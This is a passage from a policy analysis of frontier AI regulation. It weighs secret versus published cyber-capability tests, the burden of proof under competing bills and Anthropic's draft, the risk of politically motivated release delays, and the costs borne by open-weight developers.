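Developers can see failed tests, training data and suspicious accounts that outsiders can't. Governments may know from intelligence which groups are planning attacks and what they lack. An evaluator based inside a company could combine some of this information if they had a security clearance and the company could not withhold records.

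Officials have good reasons to keep test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But a fully secret test is hard to correct because outside experts can't examine it for problems. Earlier cyber results, for example, changed greatly with the token budget and the number of attempts.

De Mooy suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades the US government has published the encryption key length or computing performance at which its rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the cyber abilities that trigger a review but keep the test tasks secret. Developers would know which rules applied to them, and an attacker would learn little from the published description.

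Sharing evidence with the government also carries a risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become targets for attackers.

### Speed and the burden of proof

The 30-day review period in the June order is long enough to rerun most simulated network attacks, but far too short for a laboratory trial in biology. A longer review would catch more problems, but defenders would wait longer for useful tools.

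Speed also depends on staff. Khan argues that the strength of a rule requiring government tests before release depends on the agency's capacity to keep up. She suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The *Washington Examiner* article argues for private verifiers because suitable tests don't exist yet. That concern is reasonable for biology but less so for cyberattacks, where AISI, a government body, built one of the best-known tests. A government could test cyber abilities itself and pay outside laboratories to develop better biological trials.

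When the evidence is unclear, the outcome may depend more on who has the burden of proof than on who runs the tests. Suppose a new model completes a simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and a biological trial is too small to show whether the model helps novices. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could refuse approval until the developer provided better evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available unless the Commerce Department could persuade a judge that it posed a near-term risk of very serious harm. The department might well lose, since either a harmless or a dangerous model could produce these results.

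An approval rule is precautionary because it blocks a model's release by default, while requiring a court order to stop a release allows it by default. The precautionary rule suits a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody can undo publication. For a closed model, a government could accept more uncertainty if it could suspend access within hours and had to justify the suspension to a judge soon afterwards.

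### Political favouritism

Officials who can delay a model's release can also use that power to reward friends and punish critics. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that letting the government help choose a model's early customers could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the decision.

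These events don't prove that the June export order was political, because Mythos 5 had advanced cyber abilities that could have worried any government. But the government published no criteria, so outsiders couldn't check whether officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way. Published criteria, fixed deadlines and written reasons would make unequal treatment easier to see, and a company could use them in an appeal.

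Anthropic's draft offers the most protection from political pressure, because a judge would have to approve any suspension. The company has an obvious interest in this rule after losing access to its own models for 19 days, though the rule would also protect its competitors. The drawback is that officials might be unable to stop a model that causes many smaller harms. If the $1 billion limit applies to each incident, as it does in SB 53, ten attacks that each cost hospitals $300 million would not reach it.

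### Small and open-source developers

Most small companies would not deal with a frontier regulator, because the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft apply only above high compute thresholds. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told Keith's panel that inconsistent state rules are particularly expensive for smaller businesses. His examples concerned age checks and differing definitions of AI products, so they are a weak argument against rules that cover only a few large developers.

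Open-weight developers face a more serious problem because publishing weights is a single step that cannot be reversed. A company with a closed model can release it to a few customers, answer the regulator's questions and widen access later. Regulators would have good reason to demand stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights, but a laboratory trial could cost more than a small developer can afford. Public funding for tests would help, especially if the regulator first compared the model with those already free to download and required a trial only if it was clearly more capable.

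The SAFE AI Act's liability rules could also be harder on open-weight developers, who might have to pay for harm caused by a copy that a stranger had modified. Lawmakers could limit liability to harms the developer should have foreseen before release, so that a developer that tested its model carefully would not be responsible for every later change.
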